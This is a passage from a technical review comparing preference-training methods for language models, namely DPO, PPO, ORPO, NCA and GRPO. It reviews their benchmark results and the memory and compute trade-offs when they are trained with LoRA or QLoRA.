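| SFT on Alpaca | −2.62 | 41.6 |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | −4.19 | 55.4 |
| DPO after further SFT | −1.62 | 71.8 |
| As above, without pairs of two unsafe responses | +2.46 | 80.8 |
| As above, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | −3.22 | 86.7 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | −2.96 | 99.9 |
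| PPO from the Alpaca model | +1.69 | 99.5 |
| PPO after further SFT | +4.47 | 99.6 |

Much of DPO's problem here was the data. Further SFT, which made the starting model more similar to the preference data, raised safety by 16 points. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it by another 9 and also improved helpfulness. The chosen response in such a pair is still unsafe, so raising its likelihood teaches the model unsafe behavior. Neither change involved generating new responses.

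Training on fresh responses then raised safety to 99.9%, slightly above PPO. Iterative DPO was still less helpful than PPO, and it isn't clear why. Iterative DPO gets its labels from a learned reward model, so the labels change along with the responses. It also samples in a few large rounds, while PPO samples throughout training.

On HH-RLHF, iterative DPO scored 0.678, which closed about 63% of the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO. GPT-4 still preferred PPO, by 36% to 28%.

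Iterative DPO did worse than SFT on APPS despite nearly perfect labels, but the loss may not be the only cause, because some of the training samples did not come from the model. Xu and colleagues generated five programs per problem and, when none was correct, used the dataset's own solution as the chosen response. The 34-billion-parameter SFT model solved only 3.9% of competition-level test problems in five attempts. If the training problems were about as hard for it, nearly all of the chosen programs at that level came from the dataset. The rejected programs came from the model, so DPO could learn to tell the two apart by style.

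Ivison and colleagues report that work by Tajwar and others suggests fresh responses are most useful when the best responses are far from what the starting model tends to write. In that case, a fixed dataset might not contain anything suitable. When the starting model is already close to the target, training on stored pairs should be less of a disadvantage.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) cites two 2024 studies, Tajwar et al. and Xu et al., for the view that well-tuned PPO with on-policy sampling can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks. That is a fair reading of the evidence, although much of it comes from models that are now several generations old.

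### ORPO against DPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared ORPO with DPO in *SimPO*, which introduced their own reference-free method. SimPO trains the model to give the chosen response a higher average log-probability than the rejected one, by a set margin. The comparison of ORPO with DPO is useful because both were baselines, and the team says it tuned every baseline thoroughly.

They ran two kinds of experiment on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In the "Base" experiments they did SFT on UltraChat and then trained on the existing UltraFeedback pairs. In the "Instruct" experiments they started from a finished chat model, had it write five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a small reward model to pick the best and the worst. The AlpacaEval 2 figures correct for answer length. Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult technical questions and has no such correction:

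| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: SFT | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: ORPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 10.4 | 7.0 |
| Mistral Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 24.5 | 16.3 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3 Base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 28.5 | 32.6 | 25.8 |

DPO did better in all four cases on AlpacaEval 2, though the difference for Mistral Base is too small to matter. SimPO beat both in every case on these two tests. The methods scored nearly the same on MT-Bench.

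ORPO beat DPO only on Arena-Hard with Mistral Instruct, possibly because its answers were longer. On AlpacaEval 2, ORPO and DPO tied at 24.9% for this model without the length correction. The correction raised DPO's score and lowered ORPO's, which suggests that ORPO's answers were longer. Meng and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favours long answers.

The most striking result was for Llama 3 Instruct, where DPO gained 14.3 points over the starting model and ORPO only 2.5. The chosen responses were the model's own, so it had little to learn from ORPO's SFT term. This fits Gorbatovski and colleagues' finding that the SFT term lowers the win rate once a model has been through SFT. But the use of the model's own responses can't fully explain the result, because ORPO gained 7.4 points on Mistral Instruct with data made the same way.

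Meng and colleagues started ORPO from the same SFT models as the other methods. They mention that this worked better than starting from the pre-trained model, which is evidence against skipping the SFT stage. Using the same starting models makes the comparison of the losses fair, but their table doesn't test ORPO as a single-stage method.

They also found that SimPO, which needs no reference model, ran about 20% faster than a standard DPO implementation on eight H100 GPUs and used about 10% less memory per GPU. ORPO should save a similar amount. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the saving at 70 to 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, but the reference model's weights are a small part of what full fine-tuning has to store. The main text of the SimPO paper doesn't state that all weights were trained, although the hardware would suit full fine-tuning.

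#### Mathematics with digit errors

In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) used LoRA at rank 64 to train Falcon2-11B on worked solutions from GSM8K. For each correct step, they made a rejected version by replacing its digits with random ones, so that "48/2 = 24" might become "32/4 = 19". They first ran SFT on the correct steps for three epochs. They also tested IPO and KTO, two other relatives of DPO. IPO uses a squared loss to push the gap between the two responses toward a fixed size, and KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad.

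| Method | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 54.66 |
| SFT | 55.43 |
| DPO | 58.91 |
| IPO | 56.40 |
| KTO | 54.59 |
| ORPO | 55.42 |

ORPO and SFT each solved about 731 of the 1,319 test problems, and DPO about 777. Lahlou and colleagues tried six values of $\lambda$ and three learning rates for ORPO, and the best combination used the lowest of each, $\lambda = 0.001$ and a learning rate of $10^{-8}$. DPO's learning rate was 800 times higher. ORPO training at these settings can barely have changed the model, so the reported ORPO score is probably just the SFT score again.

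Every stronger version of ORPO that they tried on this data did worse than the SFT model without further training, but the search was coarse. They tried no learning rates between $8\times10^{-8}$ and $8\times10^{-6}$, and the highest rate was lower than the $1.4\times10^{-5}$ they used for SFT. ORPO's SFT term may also have hurt performance by repeating solutions that the model had already seen three times.

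DPO's lead is also somewhat uncertain. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and Lahlou and colleagues' plots show that they compared hyperparameters by accuracy on the GSM8K test set. This tends to inflate the score of whichever method has the most variable results. The 3.5-point gain is still interesting because the pairs differ only in their digits, and some researchers expected DPO to do poorly on near-identical pairs.

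#### Skipping SFT

*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) ranks KTO first in most tests, although Lahlou and colleagues describe it as a benchmark in which DPO beat its variants and say that their own result confirms it. The benchmark doesn't include ORPO, but it tests whether preference training can replace SFT. It also includes a method similar to ORPO, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which has no reference model and adds an SFT term to a DPO-style comparison.

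Saeidi and colleagues trained all the weights of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, either directly or after SFT on UltraChat. Without SFT, DPO and IPO did badly on MT-Bench, scoring below the SFT model, while CPO and KTO scored about as well as the SFT model. CPO's result supports the idea behind ORPO, that a loss with its own SFT term can teach a pre-trained model to chat. But KTO has no SFT term, so a loss can also do this without one.

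Skipping SFT seemed to help with mathematics:

| Method | GSM8K after SFT (%) | GSM8K without SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.62 | 36.01 |
| IPO | 31.31 | 19.86 |
| CPO | 27.89 | 34.19 |
| KTO | 34.72 | 42.15 |

The SFT model scored 26.76%. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that preference training improves mathematical problem-solving, but they don't give a score for the pre-trained model. Lahlou and colleagues report 38.51% for pre-trained Mistral 7B on GSM8K, also with five worked examples in the prompt. If the two evaluations are comparable, SFT on UltraChat lowered the model's score by about 12 points, DPO and CPO without SFT lowered it by less, and only KTO raised it.

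When training started from Mistral's chat model, CPO scored 7.08 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.51 for DPO and 7.47 for further SFT. This resembles ORPO's weak result on Llama 3 Instruct. However, every method used the same learning rate and $\beta$ of 0.1, and CPO's loss may need different settings.

Meng et al., Lahlou et al. and Saeidi et al. did not include NCA in their comparisons, so these rankings don't apply to it.

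#### More controlled tests

Many of the gaps above are a few points wide and come from a single training run per method. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) addresses this by comparing 20 variants of DPO under identical conditions, with 100 runs and a correction for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, at least one of the 20 variants would be likely to look better than DPO by luck alone.

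The paper reports a result of "0/20" and compares it to an earlier finding that most variants of generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator, didn't outperform the original in fair tests. The result covers DPO's variants as a group, so it doesn't show how ORPO in particular performs. It suggests that published wins over DPO, including those for SimPO and KTO, owe a lot to tuning and luck.

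The study also found that some rankings reversed between models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Hong and colleagues had found that ORPO did worse than DPO at 125 million parameters but better at 1.3 billion. Most of these papers compare methods at only one size per model family, so their rankings may not hold at other sizes.

### Developers' choices and newer reinforcement learning

The training methods developers choose for the models they release are another kind of evidence. In 2024 Xu and colleagues observed that the most successful products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, used PPO, while many of the strong results on academic benchmarks came from DPO. Ivison and colleagues list Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct among the models trained with DPO.

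Such choices don't necessarily show which method is better, because developers also have practical reasons to choose one. DPO needs less computing power and less engineering than PPO, which matters more to a small team than a one-point gain. A large company that already has a reward model and the software to sample responses at scale can switch to PPO with much less extra work. Published recipes also rarely compare the developer's model with one trained by the other method.

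Comparing finished models can mislead readers about PPO and DPO. When Ivison and colleagues kept the SFT model and the UltraFeedback labels the same and changed only the training method, PPO was 1.2 points better. Yet on their benchmarks, Tülu 2 with DPO averaged 61.0, while Llama 2 Chat 13B, which Meta trained from the same pre-trained model with SFT and PPO, averaged 57.7. That difference came from everything else in the recipes, such as the data.

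Training recipes show that a method works at scale and that a developer considered it worth using. They also show that the methods can be combined, for example by running several rounds of DPO on fresh responses. It is hard to tell from the final scores of such a recipe how much the DPO loss contributed.

#### Reinforcement learning without a value model or a reward model

The comparison with PPO is also becoming less relevant, because reinforcement learning no longer has to mean PPO with four models in memory. GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, uses a group average in place of the value model's estimate. As *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) sets it out, GRPO compares each reward with the average over $K$ responses to the same prompt:

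$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j$$

If one of four answers to a mathematics problem is correct and gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0, the average reward is 0.25. The correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. GRPO uses these advantages to update the policy with a clipped objective like PPO's. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

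The rewards in this example are verifiable, meaning that a program can check the answer. Xu and colleagues' programming experiments also used verifiable rewards, with tests in place of a reward model. Combining GRPO with verifiable rewards removes both the value model and the reward model, leaving the policy and, if the optional KL penalty is used, a reference model.

That is the same number of models as DPO and NCA use, or as ORPO uses if there is no KL penalty, so the memory advantage of direct methods over PPO largely disappears. Direct methods still save the time spent generating responses during training, which can be considerable for long solutions, and they can use stored data that someone has already paid for.

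For mathematics and code, then, GRPO is the reinforcement learning method to compare with ORPO and NCA. It needs fewer computing resources than PPO and, unlike the direct methods in their usual form, can learn from the model's latest attempts. In open-ended chat, a program usually can't check the answer, so reinforcement learning still needs a reward model or another model acting as judge, and the 2024 comparisons with PPO remain more relevant.

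## What LoRA changes in preference training

ORPO needs no reference model, which is part of its appeal to people with small GPUs. With LoRA, most of this advantage disappears because the frozen base model can also serve as the reference.

### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

A frozen model stored at 16 bits takes two bytes per weight, so a 7-billion-parameter reference model takes 14 GB. Training all of the weights with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for the two running averages that Adam keeps. Full fine-tuning with DPO or NCA therefore needs 126 GB, 112 GB for the model being trained and 14 GB for the reference model. ORPO, which has no reference model, saves the 14 GB, or 11% of the total.

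These figures leave out activations, the intermediate results stored during training for the backward pass. Activation memory depends on batch size and text length. ORPO doesn't reduce it by dropping the reference model, because a reference model never runs a backward pass and so doesn't need to store activations.

A rank-16 adapter on every linear layer of Llama-2 7B has about 40 million weights, which take 0.64 GB to train. The frozen base takes another 14 GB. To get the reference model's likelihoods, the software skips the adapter's correction $s\,BA$ and runs the base weights $W$ alone. This gives the model that preference training started from, because a new adapter's correction is zero and the base never changes.

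| Training | DPO or NCA | ORPO | Saved by ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 126 GB | 112 GB | 11% |
| LoRA, second copy of the base as reference | 28.6 GB | 14.6 GB | 49% |
| LoRA, adapter switched off for the reference | 14.6 GB | 14.6 GB | None |
| QLoRA, adapter switched off for the reference | 4.1 GB | 4.1 GB | None |

ORPO saves about half only when the DPO run loads a second copy of the base that it doesn't need.

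LoRA saves less memory in practice than these totals suggest. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) found that training reward models with LoRA took 43% to 74% of the peak memory of full fine-tuning. The figures above would predict about 13%. Activations probably explain much of the difference, and they also limit what a smaller adapter can save. Going from rank 16 to rank 1 would free only 0.6 GB here.

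### Computing the reference likelihoods

ORPO still saves computation under LoRA because methods that use a reference model must also run the base model, with the adapter switched off, over both responses. About half of a full backward pass is spent computing gradients for the weights, which LoRA mostly avoids because the base is frozen. If a forward pass is one unit of work, training on one response therefore takes two units instead of three. This agrees with the estimate in Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of its training library TRL, that LoRA takes about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning.

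With LoRA, ORPO takes as much computation per preference pair as four forward passes. DPO takes as much as six, because it adds two forward passes for the reference model. ORPO therefore uses a third less computation than DPO, compared with a quarter less under full fine-tuning.

A DPO user can reduce this gap by computing the reference likelihoods once before training and storing them. DPO needs only one number per response, so the likelihoods for 60,000 pairs take up less than a megabyte. This saves no computation in a single epoch, because the same forward passes happen earlier. Over three epochs, DPO takes 14 units per pair with stored likelihoods and 18 without, compared with 12 for ORPO. Storage works only for fixed responses, since a method that samples new responses has to compute new reference likelihoods for them.

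The stored log probabilities also have to come from the model that training starts from, at the same precision. Suppose someone computes them with a 16-bit base and then trains with QLoRA, and the 4-bit base lowers each token's log probability by 0.01. Over a 500-token response the difference is 5 nats, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit reward starts at −0.5 instead of zero. This error cancels in DPO if both responses shift equally, but it doesn't cancel in NCA, where it is large compared with the target of 0.693 for a chosen response.

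### PPO with shared adapters

By the same calculation, full fine-tuning with PPO needs 252 GB, 2.25 times as much as SFT. The policy and value model take 112 GB each, and the reward model and reference model take 14 GB each. Santacroce and colleagues put the ratio at more than three, but their figure includes more than weights and optimiser state.

LoRA can reduce this total in two steps. If the policy and the value model are trained as adapters on their own frozen bases, the total falls to about 57 GB. If all four models share one base, it falls to about 15 GB. The policy, value model and reward model are then three adapters on that base, and the reference model is the base without an adapter. Sharing the base requires training the reward model as an adapter on the same SFT model.

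Santacroce and colleagues found that PPO with LoRA used less memory than SFT of all the weights and still improved results on four public benchmarks. Their method, Hydra-RLHF, merges the SFT and reward models and switches LoRA off when it needs the original model. It took up to 65% less time per sample than ordinary PPO with LoRA and performed about as well.

Full fine-tuning can't share weights in this way, but it can move frozen ones off the GPU. NVIDIA's *NeMo-Aligner* toolkit (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the reference model's weights in CPU memory and moves them to the GPU when PPO needs them. It does the same with the reward model, which runs in the same job as the value model. For four 7-billion-parameter models, this would free 28 GB of GPU memory and leave 224 GB in use.

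LoRA reduces PPO's memory use more than it increases its speed, because PPO spends most of its time generating responses. When Shen and colleagues trained all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, an average step took 53.7 seconds, including 35.8 seconds generating responses and only 8.5 seconds training. Even if training took no time, each step would be only 1.19 times as fast. Sidahmed and colleagues similarly found that LoRA made reward-model training up to 1.9 times as fast, but the reinforcement learning loop only 1.05 to 1.3 times as fast.

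### Continuing or merging the SFT adapter

Someone who has used LoRA for SFT can start preference training either by continuing to train the SFT adapter or by merging it into the pre-trained base model and training a new adapter on top.

If the SFT adapter is merged into the base model before preference training, switching off the new adapter gives the SFT model, which is the right reference. If training continues with the SFT adapter instead, switching it off gives the pre-trained model, and the implicit reward then includes everything that SFT changed.

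Suppose SFT raised the log-likelihood of the chosen response by 40 nats and that of the rejected one by 30. With the pre-trained model as the reference and $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards start at 4 and 3. The DPO loss then starts at 0.313 instead of 0.693, and the gradient on the pair is about half as large as it should be. The effect on NCA is worse because its target for the chosen response's implicit reward is still 0.693. NCA would lower that response's log-likelihood by 33 nats, undoing most of what SFT achieved.

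Keeping a frozen copy of the SFT adapter preserves the right reference while the original adapter continues training. The copy takes only about 80 MB for the rank-16 adapter above. Storing the SFT model's likelihoods before preference training also works. Neither is needed for ORPO, which uses no reference model, or for a single-stage run, which has no earlier adapter to continue.

The best evidence on which option gives better results comes from Glória-Silva, Ferreira and colleagues (2024), in *Plan-Grounded Large Language Models for Dual Goal Conversational Settings*, who trained assistants that guide people through recipes. They used adapters of rank 64 on an 8-bit base, first for SFT and then for DPO. They scored the answers by their similarity to reference texts, using ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences, and BERTScore, which compares the words' vector representations:

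| Model | Adapter for DPO | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | Continued | 56.72 | 78.41 |
| OPT 1.3B | Merged, then new | 59.97 | 80.66 |
| DollyV2 3B | Continued | 53.39 | 76.17 |
| DollyV2 3B | Merged, then new | 63.22 | 82.20 |

The new adapter did better for both models, but these scores are a poor measure of preference training. The SFT models scored higher on ROUGE-L than either kind of DPO model, at 66.53 and 69.05, yet GPT-4 judged the DPO models with new adapters to give better answers than the SFT models. The table therefore shows that continued adapters moved the answers further from the reference texts than new adapters did, but not whether, or by how much, they made the answers less helpful.

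The cause of the lower scores is also unclear. Glória-Silva and colleagues describe using the frozen base as DPO's reference but don't say which reference they used for the continued adapters. If it was the pre-trained model, the problem in the worked example may explain the scores. Capacity is another possible reason, since continuing a rank-64 adapter limits the total change from both stages to rank 64, while merging lets it reach rank 128. Using the SFT model as the reference in both cases would have ruled out the first explanation.

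Under QLoRA, merging the SFT adapter into the base model can erase small changes from SFT, because the merged weights have to be rounded to four bits again to keep the memory saving. Keeping the SFT adapter separate and frozen while training a new one on top avoids this rounding, and turning off the new adapter still gives the right reference model.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning with the same objective

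Most direct comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning cover SFT or reinforcement learning, so they are only indirect evidence about ORPO, NCA and DPO.

Sidahmed and colleagues used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, with a learned reward model. They trained PaLM 2 models, with adapters only on the attention layers, and used the same reward model for every run on a given task. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the results. The table gives their scores for PaLM 2 S, the largest size they trained. The scores are the percentage of harmless responses, win rates for helpfulness and the two summarisation tasks, and the percentage of correct actions when operating a phone:

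| Training | Harmless | Helpful | Reddit summaries | Message summaries | Phone actions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 75.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 77.7 | 60.6 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 98.2 | 57.9 | 85.0 | 73.1 | 77.7 | 78.4 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 96.7 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 73.9 | 84.5 | 79.9 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 97.7 | 58.3 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 85.4 | 80.1 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 96.4 | 61.3 | 86.5 | 75.5 | 86.4 | 81.2 |
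| Full fine-tuning | 96.6 | 63.0 | 87.0 | 73.2 | 81.6 | 80.3 |

LoRA at rank 16 did about as well as full fine-tuning. According to the paper's text, higher ranks performed better, but according to a table caption, rank made no significant difference. In these figures, higher ranks helped on average, but most of the gain came from phone actions, where rank 1 did no better than SFT. On the other four tasks, the average rose by only 1.4 points from rank 1 to rank 16.

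The results were less consistent for smaller models. On Reddit summaries, the smallest model had a win rate of 48.4% with full fine-tuning and 31.7% with LoRA, a gap the paper describes as marginal. On phone actions, the middle-sized model scored 52.4% with full fine-tuning and 69.4% with LoRA. Gaps of about 17 points in opposite directions suggest that some of these runs were badly tuned or noisy.

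The reward models in the same paper are closer to DPO because they also learn from preference pairs, although they only score text and a DPO model also has to generate it. For PaLM 2 S, rank-4 LoRA was 2.1 points more accurate than full fine-tuning on harmlessness and 1.0 point more accurate on Reddit summaries, but 1.0 point less accurate on helpfulness. Rank again made little consistent difference.

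Shen and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a much larger model, Llama 2 70B. They used SteerLM, a supervised method that trains a model on responses labelled with ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, so that users can later ask for responses with the best ratings. LoRA scored 7.43 on MT-Bench and full fine-tuning scored 7.54, a difference within the benchmark's noise. LoRA needed at least 8 GPUs, and full fine-tuning needed 32.

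*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), the research behind Hugging Face's guide, tested more systematically when LoRA matches full fine-tuning. The team tried ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and searched for the best learning rate in each case. This avoids a common flaw in such comparisons, where both methods use a learning rate that suits only one of them.

In SFT, high-rank LoRA learned as quickly as full fine-tuning on typical post-training datasets. Low-rank adapters kept pace at first but then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines Lab interprets this as the adapter running out of capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning.

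The team attributes this difference to the amount of information in the training signal. SFT supplies a target for every token, while policy-gradient training supplies roughly one bit per response, indicating whether the answer was right. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each, or about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million weights, which is more than enough to store that information.

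LoRA does worse when the data exceed its capacity. Thinking Machines Lab calls this an established finding for training that resembles pre-training, and cites *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* by Biderman and colleagues (2024), whose larger experiments used about 20 billion tokens of programming and mathematics text. Preference datasets are far smaller. The paper also reports less forgetting with LoRA, which could help protect existing abilities under ORPO, whose loss has no reference model to do so. However, SFT experiments can't establish this for ORPO.

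### Learning rate, layers and rank

Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, in both SFT and reinforcement learning. The best LoRA rate changed little with rank. LoRA's correction is divided by $r$, so it is in effect an average of $r$ rank-one corrections. At the first training step, these all have the same expected size, so their average doesn't grow with rank.

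If this rule holds for preference losses, copying a learning rate from full fine-tuning will leave an adapter undertrained. Hong and colleagues trained ORPO with a peak rate of $8\times10^{-6}$, which would become about $8\times10^{-5}$ with LoRA. The highest rate Lahlou and colleagues tried for ORPO with LoRA was a tenth of that LoRA rate, so their search may have missed the useful range, although their stronger ORPO runs reduced accuracy.

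Large batches can also hurt LoRA. On a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA's performance fell more than full fine-tuning's as batch size grew, and a higher rank didn't help. This could matter for PPO, since Xu and colleagues' tuned version relied partly on large batches. For SFT, the simplest remedy is to use small batches, since both LoRA and full fine-tuning reached their lowest loss with them.

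The choice of layers had a larger effect than the number of weights. Thinking Machines Lab found that a rank-128 adapter on the MLP layers, which process each token's representation separately, did better than a rank-256 adapter on the attention layers, although both had about 0.25 billion weights. Adding attention adapters to the MLP ones did not improve results further. The pattern also held in reinforcement learning, so Sidahmed and colleagues might have gotten better LoRA results by also adapting the MLP layers.

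For DPO itself, the evidence on rank comes from Hounie, Kanatsoulis and colleagues (2024), in *LoRTA*. Their method treats the corrections for all layers as one large array and factorises that array, which takes far fewer weights than LoRA's separate matrices. They trained Llama-2 7B with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ and tested it on held-out pairs and on MT-Bench:

| Adapter | Trained weights | DPO loss | MT-Bench |
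|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 524,000 | 0.44 | 4.08 |
| LoRTA, rank 1 | 4,000 | 0.43 | 4.14 |

DPO's loss starts at 0.693, so 4,000 weights were enough to learn a good deal about which response people or judges would choose. Raising LoRTA's rank didn't steadily improve either measure, whereas in supervised fine-tuning on instructions, the loss kept falling as the adapter grew.

These ranks aren't equivalent to LoRA's, and Hounie and colleagues suggest that the DPO results may be uneven because they didn't tune the other settings. The MT-Bench scores are another reason for caution, since they are low compared with the 7.34 scored by Zephyr-beta, which went through SFT and DPO. An adapter can therefore learn to tell good responses from bad ones without learning to write good ones.

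### Does ORPO need a larger adapter than DPO?

In a single-stage ORPO run, a pre-trained model has to learn both how to answer questions and which answers people prefer. DPO normally starts from a model that has already learned to answer questions through SFT, so ORPO seems to need a higher LoRA rank than DPO.

The losses support this idea. DPO's initial loss of $\log 2$ is one bit per pair, so an adapter needs at most about 60,000 bits to memorise the labels of 60,000 pairs. NCA's initial loss of 1.386 is two bits per pair. ORPO's SFT term involves much more information. A 300-token response with an average log probability of −0.5 per token contains 150 nats, or 216 bits, so 60,000 chosen responses contain about 13 million bits. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million weights, which might be too few, while a rank-16 adapter on all layers has about 44 million.

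This calculation probably overstates the difference. Much of the 216 bits encodes incidental wording that the model doesn't need to memorise. DPO may also need more capacity than its labels alone would require, because improving the answers may take more than separating the pairs. And when SFT also uses LoRA, the SFT adapter has to learn what ORPO would learn through its SFT term, so the two-stage method needs about the same total capacity, split across two adapters.

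The idea that ORPO needs more adapter capacity than DPO after SFT is still a hypothesis. The contrast between SFT and DPO in Hounie and colleagues' results is consistent with it, but they used different datasets for the two objectives and didn't train with ORPO. Thinking Machines Lab's experiments covered only SFT and reinforcement learning. A direct test would train both methods from the same pre-trained model at ranks from 1 to 256, with a separate learning-rate search at each rank and full fine-tuning as the baseline. If the hypothesis is right, ORPO should do worse at low ranks than with full fine-tuning, while the results of DPO after a fully trained SFT stage should hardly change with rank.

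## Comparisons of the methods under LoRA and QLoRA

NCA's gains on reasoning problems came from full fine-tuning. For general chat, Chen and colleagues used QLoRA, training rank-16 adapters on the Mistral 7B SFT model from which Zephyr-beta was trained. They ran one epoch on UltraFeedback with $\beta = 0.01$ and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, ten times the rate in their full fine-tuning experiment. This matches the ratio between LoRA and full fine-tuning learning rates that Thinking Machines Lab later found.

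### NCA on UltraFeedback

NCA and InfoNCA can use all four of UltraFeedback's scored responses to a prompt, while DPO normally uses two. Chen and colleagues also tried two ways of giving DPO all the responses. One pairs the best response with each of the other three, and the other uses all six possible pairs. Human judges compared some of the models' answers with those of the DPO baseline:

| Method | Responses per prompt | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 1 (%) | Human win rate over DPO (%) |
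|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 6.45 | 85.20 | – |
| DPO (Zephyr-beta) | 2 | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| IPO | 2 | 7.45 | 90.62 | – |
| KTO | 2 | 7.12 | 91.93 | – |
| InfoNCA | 2 | 7.38 | 90.7 | – |
| NCA | 2 | 7.32 | 89.9 | – |
| InfoNCA | 3 | 7.59 | 90.2 | – |
| NCA | 3 | 7.33 | 90.3 | – |
| DPO, best against each other response | 4 | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 4 | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
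| InfoNCA | 4 | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 4 | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

The DPO baseline has exactly the scores published for Zephyr-beta, so it is probably the released model, which another team trained with its own settings, and not a QLoRA run. InfoNCA with two responses is a better stand-in for DPO, since at the default $\alpha$ its loss is practically the same as the DPO loss unless the two responses have the same score.

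NCA with two responses scored 0.06 lower than that stand-in on MT-Bench and 0.8 points lower on AlpacaEval. Both differences are too small to matter. NCA did no better than DPO on general chat when both used the same pairs and the same kind of adapter.

Using four responses instead of two raised NCA's MT-Bench score by 0.20 and InfoNCA's by 0.25. AlpacaEval rose by 0.4 points for NCA and 1.7 for InfoNCA, with a standard error of about one point on each score. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the worse responses are useful too. That seems plausible, but the improvement isn't specific to NCA, and IPO came close to four-response NCA with only two responses.

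The human judgments are noisier than they look. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and every win rate in the table is a multiple of 1/160, which suggests one judgment per turn. If so, NCA won about 95 of 160 comparisons, and its win rate has a standard error of roughly four percentage points. NCA probably beat the DPO baseline, but a version of DPO that pairs the best response with each of the others won about 93 comparisons, so NCA's lead over ordinary DPO may come mostly from the additional responses.

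DPO on all six pairs did worse with the judges, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its lack of a theoretical guarantee. A simpler possible reason is that three of the six pairs don't include the best response, so they train the model to prefer one mediocre response to another.

The paper's table also lists Mistral-ORPO-beta, which scores 7.32 on MT-Bench and 91.41% on AlpacaEval. These scores don't show whether ORPO or NCA is the better method, because the starting model, data and training settings all differ.

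#### Staying close to the chosen response

Chen and colleagues print a few sample answers to show that the NCA model stays closer to the chosen responses than the DPO model does. In one, the NCA model repeats the chosen response word for word. In another, the task is to count how often the word "a" occurs in "a green double decker bus sitting on top of a parking lot". The correct answer is two, but the chosen response, which GPT-4 had scored 9 out of 10, gives three. The NCA model also answers three, while the DPO model answers eleven.

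These examples are hand-picked, but they illustrate how NCA's target for each chosen response can affect the model. Staying close to the chosen response helps when it is a correct solution, but if GPT-4 has overrated a wrong answer, NCA can train the model to make the same mistake.

### NCA without a reference model

With QLoRA, the reference model takes almost no additional memory, so dropping it would mainly save computation. Chen and colleagues tested what this would do to NCA and InfoNCA. They replaced the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\mu)$ with $\beta\log\pi_\theta$, and in a further version added an SFT term. They also measured the KL divergence from the SFT model:

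| Method | Implicit reward | MT-Bench | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 6.45 | 0.00 |
| InfoNCA | With reference | 7.63 | 0.47 |
| InfoNCA | No reference | 4.65 | 4.39 |
| InfoNCA | No reference, SFT term added | 7.15 | 0.26 |
| NCA | With reference | 7.52 | 0.39 |
| NCA | No reference | 5.82 | 3.32 |
| NCA | No reference, SFT term added | 6.88 | 0.09 |

Without the reference, both methods moved the model eight or nine times as far from its starting point and made it worse than the SFT model. The SFT term stopped this drift, but it kept NCA's model so close to the starting point that the model gained only 40% as much on MT-Bench as it did when NCA used a reference.

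Removing $\mu$ probably does so much damage because the log-likelihood of a whole response is a sum over its tokens, so long responses have much lower values. At an average of −0.5 per token and $\beta = 0.01$, a 200-token response starts training with an implicit reward of −1 and a 600-token one with −3. With a reference, both start at zero. Without one, InfoNCA treats the pair as badly misranked if the longer response is better and as nearly solved if it is worse, so length affects the size of the correction regardless of the responses' quality.

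With four responses and a small $\alpha$, NCA also has a target of about $\ln 4$, or 1.39, for the best response. The new implicit reward can never reach this target because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the loss keeps pushing up the best response's probability for as long as training continues.

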